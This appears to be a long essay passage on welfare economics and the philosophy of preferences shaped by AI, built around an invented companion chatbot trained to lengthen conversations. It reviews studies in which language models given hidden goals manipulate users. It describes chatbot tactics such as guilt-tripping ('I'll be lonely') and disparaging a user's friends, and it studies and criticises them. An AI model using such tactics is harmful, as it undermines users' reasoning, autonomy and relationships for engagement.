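The theorems cover a person whose tastes depend only on their own consumption. Von Weizsäcker recognises that other people also influence tastes, and expects similar results when people imitate one another. If neighbours' purchases make a product more attractive, past purchases encourage further ones, much as they do with a habit. But people who use fashion to stand out want something less once everyone has it, so their tastes could easily go in a circle.

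He also admits that the welfare economics of imitation is more complex, because the way people influence one another can itself change, for example with information technology. A feed that decides whose purchases and opinions a user sees is one such change. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (von Weizsäcker, 2017), he argues that the legitimacy of such influence depends on competition between those who exert it. This adds a condition about how tastes arise that the theorems don't require.

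His optimism about innovation depends heavily on what people think of it afterwards. Majorities tend to prefer what they already have, so he expects a society that decided everything by vote to stagnate. Markets avoid this because "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs can launch products that most people would have rejected in advance. Once the products exist, people's tastes change, and they show their approval by buying them.

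People's later approval of a new product is weak evidence that it made them better off, though many products no doubt have. If preferences favour the status quo, people will often approve of a change once they are used to it, even if they would have been equally content without it. Von Weizsäcker's stricter definition of an improvement requires the person to prefer the new option before switching to it. Early smartphone buyers met that requirement, but people who bought one later because their bank or their child's school expected them to have one may not have, even if they would now refuse to give it up.

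## Judging how the preference was formed

Von Weizsäcker's theorems require people to accept each change, whatever their reasons. Many philosophers think a preference has authority only if it formed in an acceptable way. If they are right, an assessor who can't choose between someone's old and new tastes by comparing them may still be able to rule one out because of how it formed.

Suppose Nora starts talking to a companion chatbot in January, for about ten minutes a day. By June she talks to it for two hours every evening and would rather do that than see her friends. The company trained the chatbot to make conversations longer, and four of its habits have that effect. It remembers her news and asks about it. It ends nearly every reply with a question. When she mentions going to bed, it tells her it will be lonely. It keeps suggesting that her friends don't understand her.

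### Wants that shrink to fit what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, asked why satisfying a want should count as a benefit if the person has that want only because everything better was out of reach. He objected to changes like the fox's, which happen unnoticed as a way of escaping frustration, but not to people deliberately training themselves to want less.

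Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied this idea to poverty and to the position of women. Sen cited a 1944 health survey from near Calcutta in which 48.5% of widowers, but only 2.5% of widows, described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not consider their conditions unhealthy until they learned otherwise from a government programme. Such preferences are adapted to deprivation, and satisfying them may leave people badly off.

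If Nora's friends moved away in February, her fondness for the chatbot may be an adapted preference, even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. An assessor could offer her other company and see whether the preference lasts. But adapting is often sensible. Someone who takes up painting after going deaf really loves painting, and nobody should discount that because music was no longer available. Officials can also use the idea of adapted preferences as an excuse to overrule poor people. When there is evidence that people have adapted, it is better to give them more options and ask them again than to decide for them.

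### Did the influence bypass reasoning?

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes, wants or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why both verbs are needed. Subliminal advertising would bypass reasoning completely if it worked as people imagine. Guilt trips and peer pressure don't bypass it completely, but most people would call them manipulative too. When the chatbot tells Nora it will be lonely, she reasons that leaving would hurt someone, so she stays. She is reasoning, but from a claim that the company has no grounds for making.

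"Weakening" covers this case, but it is a matter of degree. One friendly question at the end of a chat seems harmless, but fifty in a row after midnight are harder to defend. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2025 book *Manipulation* proposes a right not to be manipulated, has defined manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, so the judgment depends heavily on how much engagement is sufficient.

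Another difficulty is that a chatbot may have no intentions. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for belief, desire or emotion. It is unclear whether a chatbot has any view about such norms, and Nora's chatbot may have learned its habits only because they lengthened conversations. The philosopher Michael Klenk's description of manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless" fits this case better, because a reward based only on the length of a conversation does not depend on whether a reply helps Nora think.

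### Was it hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains much of what seems wrong with a system that looks helpful while serving someone else. But nagging and guilt-tripping can be manipulative too, and people usually notice them. Some philosophers therefore say that only the intention has to be hidden. Nora can see every question the chatbot asks, but not that the company trained it to keep her talking.

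People are bad at noticing such aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

| Version of GPT-4o | Moved to a harmful option in emotional problems |
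|---|---|
| Told to help the user | 12.8% |
| Given a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option | 42.3% |
| Given the same goal and a list of psychological tactics | 41.5% |

In shopping problems, the figure was about 60% for both manipulative versions and either 28.3% or 35.8% for the helpful one (the paper gives both). More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative versions helpful. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten mentioned suspecting an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them directly.

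Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This goes a little too far. GPT-4o evidently didn't need a list of tactics, but even the version without one had participants' personality scores and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities, so the experiment didn't test a hidden objective on its own. The participants were also playing an imaginary person, and might have been more careful with their own friendships.

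Disclosure would end the secrecy but might not end the manipulation. Even if the company told Nora that it trains the chatbot to prolong conversations, she could still feel guilty when the chatbot says "I'll be lonely."

### Would she endorse it on learning how it worked?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wants about their wants. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, and on Frankfurt's view the craving is then not fully his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes his condition for autonomy as wholeheartedly wanting to be moved by the desire one acts on. Nora may well meet this condition, because by June she is glad that she likes the chatbot so much.

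But the chatbot may have produced her gladness as well as her fondness. If we then ask whether she endorses being glad, the same doubt applies to her answer, and to every further answer of this kind. It is also unclear whether endorsing a want requires approving of it or only admitting that it is one's own. People have many wants, such as a taste for gossip, that are clearly their own but that they don't approve of.

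John Christman argues that a want is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting reasonably well on how it developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* stress that endorsement doesn't count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. Nora's opinion of the chatbot halfway through a midnight conversation with it would therefore carry little weight. An assessor could show her how the company trained the chatbot, ask her to spend two weeks without it, and then ask what she thinks of the way she came to like it.

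Her answer may still be hard to interpret. In 2013, the physician Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose between comfort care and treatment to prolong life. 77% chose comfort care when the form had it ticked in advance, but only 43% did when the form had the other option ticked. The researchers then told patients that the default had been picked at random and let them change their answers, but only two of 132 did. It seems more likely that many had no settled preference to go back to than that they approved of their choices on reflection. In the book-shopping experiment, too, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning that the shop had steered them.

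### Could she have refused it or gone back?

A person who can easily leave has some protection even if they never think about how an influence works. Nora could have refused the chatbot's influence if the company had told her about it in January and offered a version without it. She can still leave easily if she can cancel in a minute, take her saved conversations and still call her friends. Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for obstacles that companies deliberately add to discourage a choice, such as a cancellation page that is hard to find.

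This test is easier to check than the others because it depends less on Nora's state of mind. But being able to leave protects only people who want to leave. If the chatbot has changed what she wants, she may stay for that reason alone, and her friends may stop inviting her in the meantime. An assessor therefore needs to know how easily she could leave both before and after she became attached.

The tests give different verdicts on the chatbot's four habits:

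| Habit | Weakens reasoning? | Hidden? | Likely to be endorsed? | Easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers her news | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she can switch memory off |
| Ends replies with a question | A little, by making it awkward to stop | Only the purpose | Perhaps | Yes, if there is a setting |
| Tells her it will be lonely | Yes, through guilt | Not the guilt | Probably not | Hard in the moment |
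| Runs down her friends | Yes, if it has no evidence | The purpose | Probably not | Harder as her friends drift away |

Her fondness has a fairly good history if it comes mostly from the chatbot's memory, but a bad one if it comes from the chatbot's remarks about her friends. All four habits probably contributed. To find out how much each one did, an assessor would need to compare users of versions that each lacked one habit.

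### If every preference has causes nobody chose

Nobody chooses their parents, their first language or the town they grow up in, and these influence what people want far more than any chatbot has so far. Even the standards people use to examine their wants have causes they didn't choose. If unchosen causes deprive a preference of authority, then no preference has any, and if they don't, it seems arbitrary to object when the cause is software. Hayek made an economic version of this argument in his reply to Galbraith.

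A historical account can judge a preference by whether the influence behind it left the person able to examine the preference and reject it if necessary, without requiring that people create themselves. A strict upbringing that included books and arguments may pass this test even if a milder one that punished every question fails. The test answers the claim that all causes are alike, but it doesn't give a clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any plausible account must count most adults as autonomous, so an assessor can't set the standard so high that ordinary childhoods fail it.

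Another reply is that intention matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a company isn't entitled to exploit Nora's loneliness just because something will always influence her.

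The example is convincing about what Jones did wrong but less helpful for judging welfare, because the rival would have been just as late if Jones had bumped him by accident. Likewise, if Nora's new preference is a bad guide to what is good for her, it would be just as bad if the chatbot had acquired its habits by chance. Intentions therefore matter for assigning blame, but an assessor of Nora's welfare needs to know how the influence affected her judgment.

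### Counting tactics and measuring effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a large set of experiments by Google DeepMind researchers, separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to undermine someone's reasoning is a process harm whether or not it works. An outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests.

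The study's 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

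The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. There, the version told to manipulate used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the version not told to manipulate did so in 8.8%. Yet both versions changed people's views and actions about equally often in these conversations. In the other two domains, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures but not others.

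Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

Because the frequency of tactics did not consistently predict their success, a developer can't measure one in place of the other. Removing "I'll be lonely" from Nora's chatbot would stop it from wronging her in that way, but might not reduce the time she spends with it in the evenings. A chatbot that changes many minds may be doing so with good arguments.

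The study's measure of outcomes does not show how much harm anyone suffered. The model argued for the steady fund with some people and the risky one with others, and the study counted a shift towards either. Results also differed between countries. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, the category that includes Nora's case.

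### Value judgments in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for situations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call a value judgment distorted when it is not true to the person's deeper values. Transcripts rarely reveal those values, so they measured the potential for distortion by how far users handed moral judgments over to Claude.

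According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, 1 in 210 had moderate potential and 1 in 70 had mild potential. In a typical serious case, a user repeatedly asked whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, without asking what the user valued in a relationship. Users showed severe attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 conversations.

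These rates are approximate. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can mean that a mild case is graded as moderate.

The researchers found no demonstrable case of a distorted value judgment in the December sample. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's view of their partner would not see that view as distorted, and so would not report it.

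Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had actually occurred. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified the cases. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings alone could therefore reward the conversations most likely to distort users' judgment.

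Anthropic writes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these verdicts and usually accept them. Most of these conversations might therefore pass the tests for hidden influence and for freedom to leave. They do less well on Christman's test, because a user who accepts one verdict after another has done little reflecting. But deferring can be a considered choice, as when a person asks a priest or an old friend for advice, and a transcript rarely shows whether it was.

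### What a good history can establish

Suppose Nora learns how the company trained the chatbot, spends a month without it, sees her friends, and then decides to go back to using it two hours a night. Her decision would be good evidence that the preference is her own, and an assessor would need a strong reason to set that preference aside.

It doesn't follow that the two hours are good for Nora. People can knowingly choose things that make their lives worse, as Parfit's reluctant poet does. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that a life shaped by a person's own values and choices is better, other things being equal. If so, the way Nora came to her preference is part of her welfare. But other things may not be equal if she now sleeps five hours a night and has nobody to call in an emergency.

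A bad history doesn't show that a preference is bad for someone either. If the chatbot used guilt to get Nora to see a doctor about a lump, it manipulated her but may also have saved her life. Rejecting her June preference also doesn't show which preference to use instead. Her January preference for seeing friends might have a bad history too, such as a fear of being alone that she picked up from a bullying classmate.

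Sometimes a person's earlier and later preferences were both formed well. Someone who loved city life at 25 and loves the countryside at 50 may have come to each taste freely and with full information. Process tests can't help an assessor choose between the two. To judge which life is better for that person, the assessor needs evidence about the lives themselves, such as health, friendships and what the person can do in each place.

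## Measuring welfare by standards other than preferences

Suppose Nora has gone back to spending two hours a night with her chatbot, knowing how the company trained it. An assessor could judge whether this is good for her without relying on what she wants. They could ask how she feels, find out what she is able to do, compare her life with a list of things that make lives go well, or count the options open to her. These measures are useful when an AI system has helped to form a person's preferences, because their results can differ from those preferences, although AI can distort the measures too.

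### Asking people how their lives are going

Researchers measure reported well-being in two main ways. They ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10, or they ask people how they feel at particular moments and average the answers.

Average ratings of experience depend on which moments people are asked about. Suppose that in January Nora spent two hours a day with friends, which she rated at 7, and rated her other 14 waking hours at 6. She now spends those two hours with the chatbot and rates them at 8, but rates the rest of her day at 5. A company that surveys her only about those two hours will see an improvement from 7 to 8, but her average for the whole day has fallen from about 6.1 to 5.4.

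Surveying the whole day doesn't remove every distortion. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries while she lived on fast food would have raised both her mood and her life satisfaction. *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (Berggren, 2026) models the opposite mistake, in which people's standards rise as they develop, so their reported satisfaction falls even as their lives get better. Someone with a good AI piano tutor, for example, may become a much better player but also much harder to please. Berggren recommends also tracking expectations and measuring meaning and personal growth.

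People can also change how they use the survey scale. If the chatbot calls everything "amazing", Nora may get used to superlatives and give an 8 to a life she would once have called a 6, though she thinks no better of it. To check for this, researchers can ask her in January and again in June to rate the life of the same fictional stranger. If that rating also rises by two points, her use of the scale has probably changed, though the chatbot may instead have changed her view of what makes a life good. Randomly assigning people to chatbots doesn't solve this problem, since the chatbot may affect how one group answers.

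### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play long after the pleasure has gone.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation in chatbot users. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity, which is harder for users to override than a written instruction. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four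 weeks.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | +4 points |
| How helpful the conversations were | No clear difference |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
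| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

On average, wanting and liking diverged. As the weeks passed, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, and faster with warmer versions. People also came to feel less understood, so the growing attachment doesn't look like a deepening friendship. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

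The evidence about individuals is weaker. Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown this pattern if the two had changed independently. For most people, wanting and liking moved in the same direction. A warm version of the chatbot made the pattern somewhat more common, adding about one case for every 23 people, which implies that roughly a fifth of those with a cold version showed it too. The combination of a warm version and personal and emotional topics added about one case for every 11 people.

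The health results are precise enough to rule out all but small average differences between warm and cold versions. They don't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because everyone in the trial talked to one. In a separate study, people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional topics for the whole month, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. The trial also tested only ten minutes a day for a month, much less than Nora's two hours a night.

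An assessor would rate the warm chatbots highly based on what people wanted afterwards, but would find no benefit to users' health. Ratings from a first conversation, which resemble the data developers commonly use for training, would overstate how engaging people find warmth after a month.

### Combining choices with feelings

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that neither choices nor happiness scores alone are enough to measure welfare. In their example, Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She would love to be given all of it but would feel guilty taking it herself, so she always splits it equally. She would also feel guilty delegating the decision to someone who will give her everything, so none of her choices can reveal the outcome she would like best.

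Nora's late nights raise the same problem. If she keeps talking to the app because leaving makes her feel guilty, her choice doesn't show that she would be worse off if it closed by itself at eleven. She might even feel too guilty to set a timer.

Happiness scores have a different weakness. Suppose Norman rates how well fed he feels at 3 and how rested he feels at 6. If he then rates his happiness at 4, he has given hunger twice as much weight as tiredness, and if he rates his satisfaction at 5, he has done the reverse. The weights come from what he takes "happiness" and "satisfaction" to mean, and nothing shows that either set is right for judging his welfare.

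Their method takes the feelings from surveys and the weights from choices. Researchers ask people what they would feel under each option, then estimate from their choices how much each feeling matters to them. In its simplest form, the value of a situation is

$$V=\sum_k w_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feeling $k$ and $w_k$ is its estimated weight. Researchers can then use the same weights to value situations that people didn't choose for themselves. Suppose Norma's choices imply a weight of 1 on financial satisfaction and −2 on guilt, both on five-point scales.

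| Situation | Satisfaction | Guilt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma takes everything | 5 | 4 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Norma splits the money | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 5 | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The method correctly predicts that she will split the money, but also shows that she would be better off if somebody else gave her all of it.

In an online experiment, Bernheim and colleagues had people choose between ways of dividing money, such as $2.00 for themselves and $0.50 for a partner versus $4.00 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. Participants reported seven reactions, including guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction. By the weights estimated for these reactions, participants were better off with any given division when the computer had picked it, especially if it was unequal. Their own choices therefore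 exaggerated how much they gained from fairer divisions, in some cases enough to reverse the ranking. Happiness and satisfaction scores also missed some of what mattered to their choices.

The stakes were only a few dollars, but people also reported in surveys that unpleasant emotions lead them to avoid decisions about money, health and careers. They expected measures such as regular reminders to help them more if taking part was voluntary. So an app that closed automatically might relieve Nora's guilt but annoy her by taking the decision away.

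This method is a good way to separate the value of an outcome from the discomfort of choosing it. It doesn't settle whether to use Nora's January or June preferences, because the weights come from choices, and a chatbot could change those choices too. It also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. On that assumption, a chatbot that pretended to love Nora would be as good for her as a person who really did, as long as she never noticed the difference.

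### What people are able to do and be

Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and living with and for others. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

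Capabilities are a useful check on preferences adapted to deprivation, because a woman who doesn't mind going without clean water still lacks it. Capabilities are hard to measure because researchers mostly observe what people do and seldom what they could have done. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen's work inspired, combines life expectancy, schooling and average income, so it mostly measures people's achievements or resources rather than their capabilities.

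For Nora, an assessor could ask whom she can call in an emergency, whether she can afford an evening out, and whether she can get through a week without the chatbot. They could also test some of these directly, for instance by giving her theatre tickets and seeing whether she finds anyone to go with.

AI makes capabilities harder to assess because it can improve what a person can do with it while weakening what they can do without it. Someone who has used a writing assistant for years may write excellent letters with it but worse letters alone than they used to. An assessor should test them with and without the assistant, and ask how likely they are to lose access to it. If its owner can double the price or shut it down, the person's ability to write a good letter is less secure than it looks.

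### Lists of what is good for people

Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, achievement and friendship. The main difference from the capabilities approach is that these goods count only if the person actually has them. A person who could make friends but never does has the capability without the friendships.

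*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds on six domains that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses to measure flourishing. He treats financial security as a means to the other five, which are good in themselves. The table shows scores out of 10 that Nora might get.

| Domain | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 6 | 9 |
| Physical and mental health | 7 | 6 |
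| Meaning and purpose | 5 | 7 |
| Character | 7 | 7 |
| Social relationships | 7 | 3 |
| Financial security | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 38 | 38 |

With equal weights, the total is the same in January and June. If happiness counts double, June is better by 47 to 44, but if relationships count double, January is better by 45 to 41. The total also doesn't show that her social life collapsed. An assessor could set a floor, such as 4 out of 10 in every domain, below which gains elsewhere can't compensate, and June would then fail under any weights.

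An assessor could also fill in such a table with measures other than ratings. Ruan and colleagues want to combine validated survey questions with records of behaviour and circumstances. Behavioural records are less vulnerable to flattery but easier to game. If the assessor counted the messages Nora sent to friends, the company could have the chatbot write them for her.

A measure of relationships should also include time away from the software. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering versions ended up more likely to return to the chatbot and less satisfied with their in-person social interactions, a loss that a survey about the chatbot alone would have missed.

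### Counting options instead of wants

In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden proposes judging people's opportunities without asking which ones they prefer. He aims to keep consumer sovereignty without assuming that people's preferences are consistent. Under his criterion, a person's position improves when they gain options without losing any.

Ana's values for the book and the feed show why this still holds when tastes change. The table gives the value of the best item on each of three free menus.

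| Menu | By Ana's old values | By Ana's new values |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | 10 | 8 |
| Feed only | 6 | 14 |
| Book or feed | 10 | 14 |

Her old and new values give different rankings of the book alone and the feed alone. But by any set of values, having both available is at least as good as having only one. The opportunity criterion therefore ranks the larger menu above each smaller one, but it doesn't rank the two smaller menus against each other, because neither contains the other. This is a serious gap, since most real changes remove some options and add others.

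An AI system can also leave a person's formal options intact while reducing the ones she can use. Suppose Nora's town has a choir, a running club and an advanced French class. The chatbot adds a fourth way to spend an evening, so her position improves by Sugden's criterion. But the assistant on her phone never mentions the choir, and she has let her French go because an app translates everything for her. In practice, her options have fallen from three to two, the running club and the chatbot.

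An assessor could ask Nora to list what she could do tonight, remind her of anything she missed, and find out what stops her from doing each thing. This would be more informative than the official menu, but the assessor would have to decide how difficult an option must be to count as unavailable, and whether 50 nearly identical videos count as 50 options or one. Those decisions require some view of which differences matter, and Sugden's criterion was attractive partly because it needed no such view.

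The criterion also never counts an added option as harmful, even a cigarette. Sugden defends it by appealing to the moral value of opportunity and responsibility. The pianist who sold a piano and then paid more for a similar one could have kept the original, so by this standard there was nothing wrong with the market. That judgement is reasonable for an adult selling a piano, but less so for a lonely 13-year-old offered an AI companion designed to be hard to leave. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it draws too little on psychology.

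Sugden turned to opportunity partly because he rejected the idea that people who choose inconsistently have consistent preferences hidden underneath. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that such hidden preferences are implausible. She also thinks that what people would want with full information can be a poor guide to their interests now, since someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read. But she argues that economists can still follow Bernheim and Rangel and rank one outcome above another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If she is right, opportunity is a useful additional test that economists can adopt without giving up on ranking outcomes.

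### Two proposals for an economy shaped by AI

Ruan's theory of value combines several of these standards. It defines the value of anything, including an AI system, as how much that thing adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. An assessor would report effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, effects on people's control over their own lives, and how the gains and losses are shared. A companion measure, Return on Flourishing, compares the improvement with the resources used to achieve it.

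Suppose two firms use identical AI to halve the hours of human work needed for each unit of output, and their profits rise equally. One quickly dismisses its staff and gives most of the gains to shareholders. The other retrains people, shortens the working week and shares the profits. The firms would score about equally on productivity but not on Ruan's profile, so an assessor has to judge the AI together with the institution that uses it.

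Ruan also argues that the more power a system has over what people want, the less its owners can rely on engagement or purchases as evidence of benefit. They would then need stronger evidence from other sources, including independent measures of well-being and proof that people can reverse the change. This is sensible, and it would put the burden of proof on Nora's chatbot company. The theory as a whole is much harder to apply. Assessors would have to consider future generations, ecosystems and even a society's "collective expansion of consciousness", which Ruan accepts no single score can represent. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial.

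In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a preference ranking records that someone puts work before family, but not whether they do so out of ambition or because of pressure from others. They propose "thick" models of value, which represent people's values along with the reasons for them and their connections to other values and shared norms. These models should separate values from passing tastes and addictions, represent what people care about collectively, and help apply old values to new situations.

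An assessor would first ask Nora what she thinks makes a friendship real. She might say that friends help each other and tell each other hard truths. The assessor would then check how often these things happen during her evenings, rather than how long the evenings last. This check is more informative than a preference for "connection", which two hours of chat might seem to satisfy. It can still mislead if the chatbot has influenced her answer, since by June she may say that a real friend always listens and never disagrees.

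Edelman and colleagues point out that attempts to clean up preferences already depend on outside values, for example to decide which choices an addiction has distorted. Their own approach depends on such values too, because somebody must decide what counts as a value rather than a fad. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Who chooses the list and the weights

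All these standards except Sugden's let an assessor conclude that something is bad for people who want it, so critics call them paternalistic. Ruan replies that judging by preferences isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever already influences what people want. She would rather have value judgments made openly, where people can contest them, than privately by companies. This is a good reply to the claim that an assessor can avoid value judgments, but it doesn't show that an official's open judgment is better than Nora's own, or justify taking her chatbot away.

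Ruan would let affected communities help choose the goods and their weights. She admits that governments, companies, experts or majorities could capture the process, and asks for independent measurement, protection for minorities and a right of appeal. AI adds a further difficulty because the systems being assessed can influence the public debate about how to assess them.

Researchers can also estimate weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical lives. The surveys in *What Do People Want?* suggest that people care a lot about family and security, and that theories of well-being may overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction. This method gives ordinary people more say than a panel of philosophers would. But the weights then come from preferences, so if AI has made people care less about family, the weight on family will be lower too.

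An assessor can often avoid settling on exact weights by trying every plausible set and checking whether the verdict changes. If Nora's health, friendships and finances all got worse while nothing improved, the weights wouldn't matter. In the table above they decide the result, so the case is unclear unless relationships have a floor.

### Keeping preferences as limits

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, proposes a way to use other evidence without giving up on preferences. With large interventions such as climate policy, economists can't easily identify a person's real preferences by checking which ones fit the rest of their outlook, because the intervention may change that outlook too. Moving the cakes in a cafeteria doesn't change someone's plan to run a marathon. But when Ljubljana closed its centre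 to cars, residents who had protested came to approve, and their feelings about walking, noise and the value of a quick journey may also have changed. An AI system that someone uses for hours every day could have similarly broad effects.

The article proposes treating preferences as a range. Suppose an efficient appliance offers an even chance of saving €1,500 or losing €1,000. Someone who counts losses double values it at 750 − 1,000 = −€250. If a law makes such appliances standard, the same person may come to count gains and losses equally, and would then value it at 750 − 500 = +€250. On this view, the person's preference is imprecise and covers everything between −€250 and +€250. Thoma similarly argues that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that their welfare can be measured precisely now.

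An assessor first leaves out preferences that rest on false beliefs. If the range of welfare estimates based on the remaining preferences is entirely positive or entirely negative, it shows whether the person is better or worse off. If the range includes zero, the assessor turns to other evidence of what is good for people, such as a randomised trial that measured health. The assessor can use that evidence to choose an estimate within the range but not outside it, so preferences still limit what anyone may impose on a person for their own good.

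For Ana's swap, the range runs from a loss of €9 by her old values to a gain of €1 by her new ones. Evidence about her sleep or friendships could support a verdict that she lost or gained, but an assessor couldn't use it to claim that she had gained €5, because that is outside the range.

This approach is sensible because it relies mainly on preferences when they agree and gives other measures the most weight when they don't. It is less reliable when a company can change people's tastes. If the feed had made Ana value it at €30 instead of €14, the top of the range would have risen from €1 to €17, leaving far more room for a favourable verdict. Correcting false beliefs wouldn't prevent this, since she may know all the facts about the feed. An assessor would also have to use evidence about how preferences formed to exclude those that came from manipulation.

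## A worked assessment of social media feeds

Ana, Nora and their numbers are invented, but researchers have collected real data on social media feeds. They have asked people how much they would want to be paid to leave Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, measured how people feel after leaving, and asked whether people would prefer that nobody around them used these services. No single service has a figure for every yardstick, but together the experiments cover enough to work through a complete assessment.

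The assessor must first choose a comparison. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to close their accounts for a while and compare them with users who keep theirs. Closing an account removes friends' photos and event invitations along with the ranking algorithm, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole service. To judge the algorithm alone, an assessor would give the comparison group a chronological feed, as the researchers working with Meta did.

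### The price of leaving

A common way to find out what a free service is worth to someone is to ask them the lowest payment they would accept to give it up for a month. Suppose a user names $50. A computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is above $50, the user receives the full offer and has to give up the service for the month. If it is lower, the user keeps the service and receives no money. Users gain nothing by exaggerating, because someone who would leave for $50 but says $80 could miss an offer of $65.

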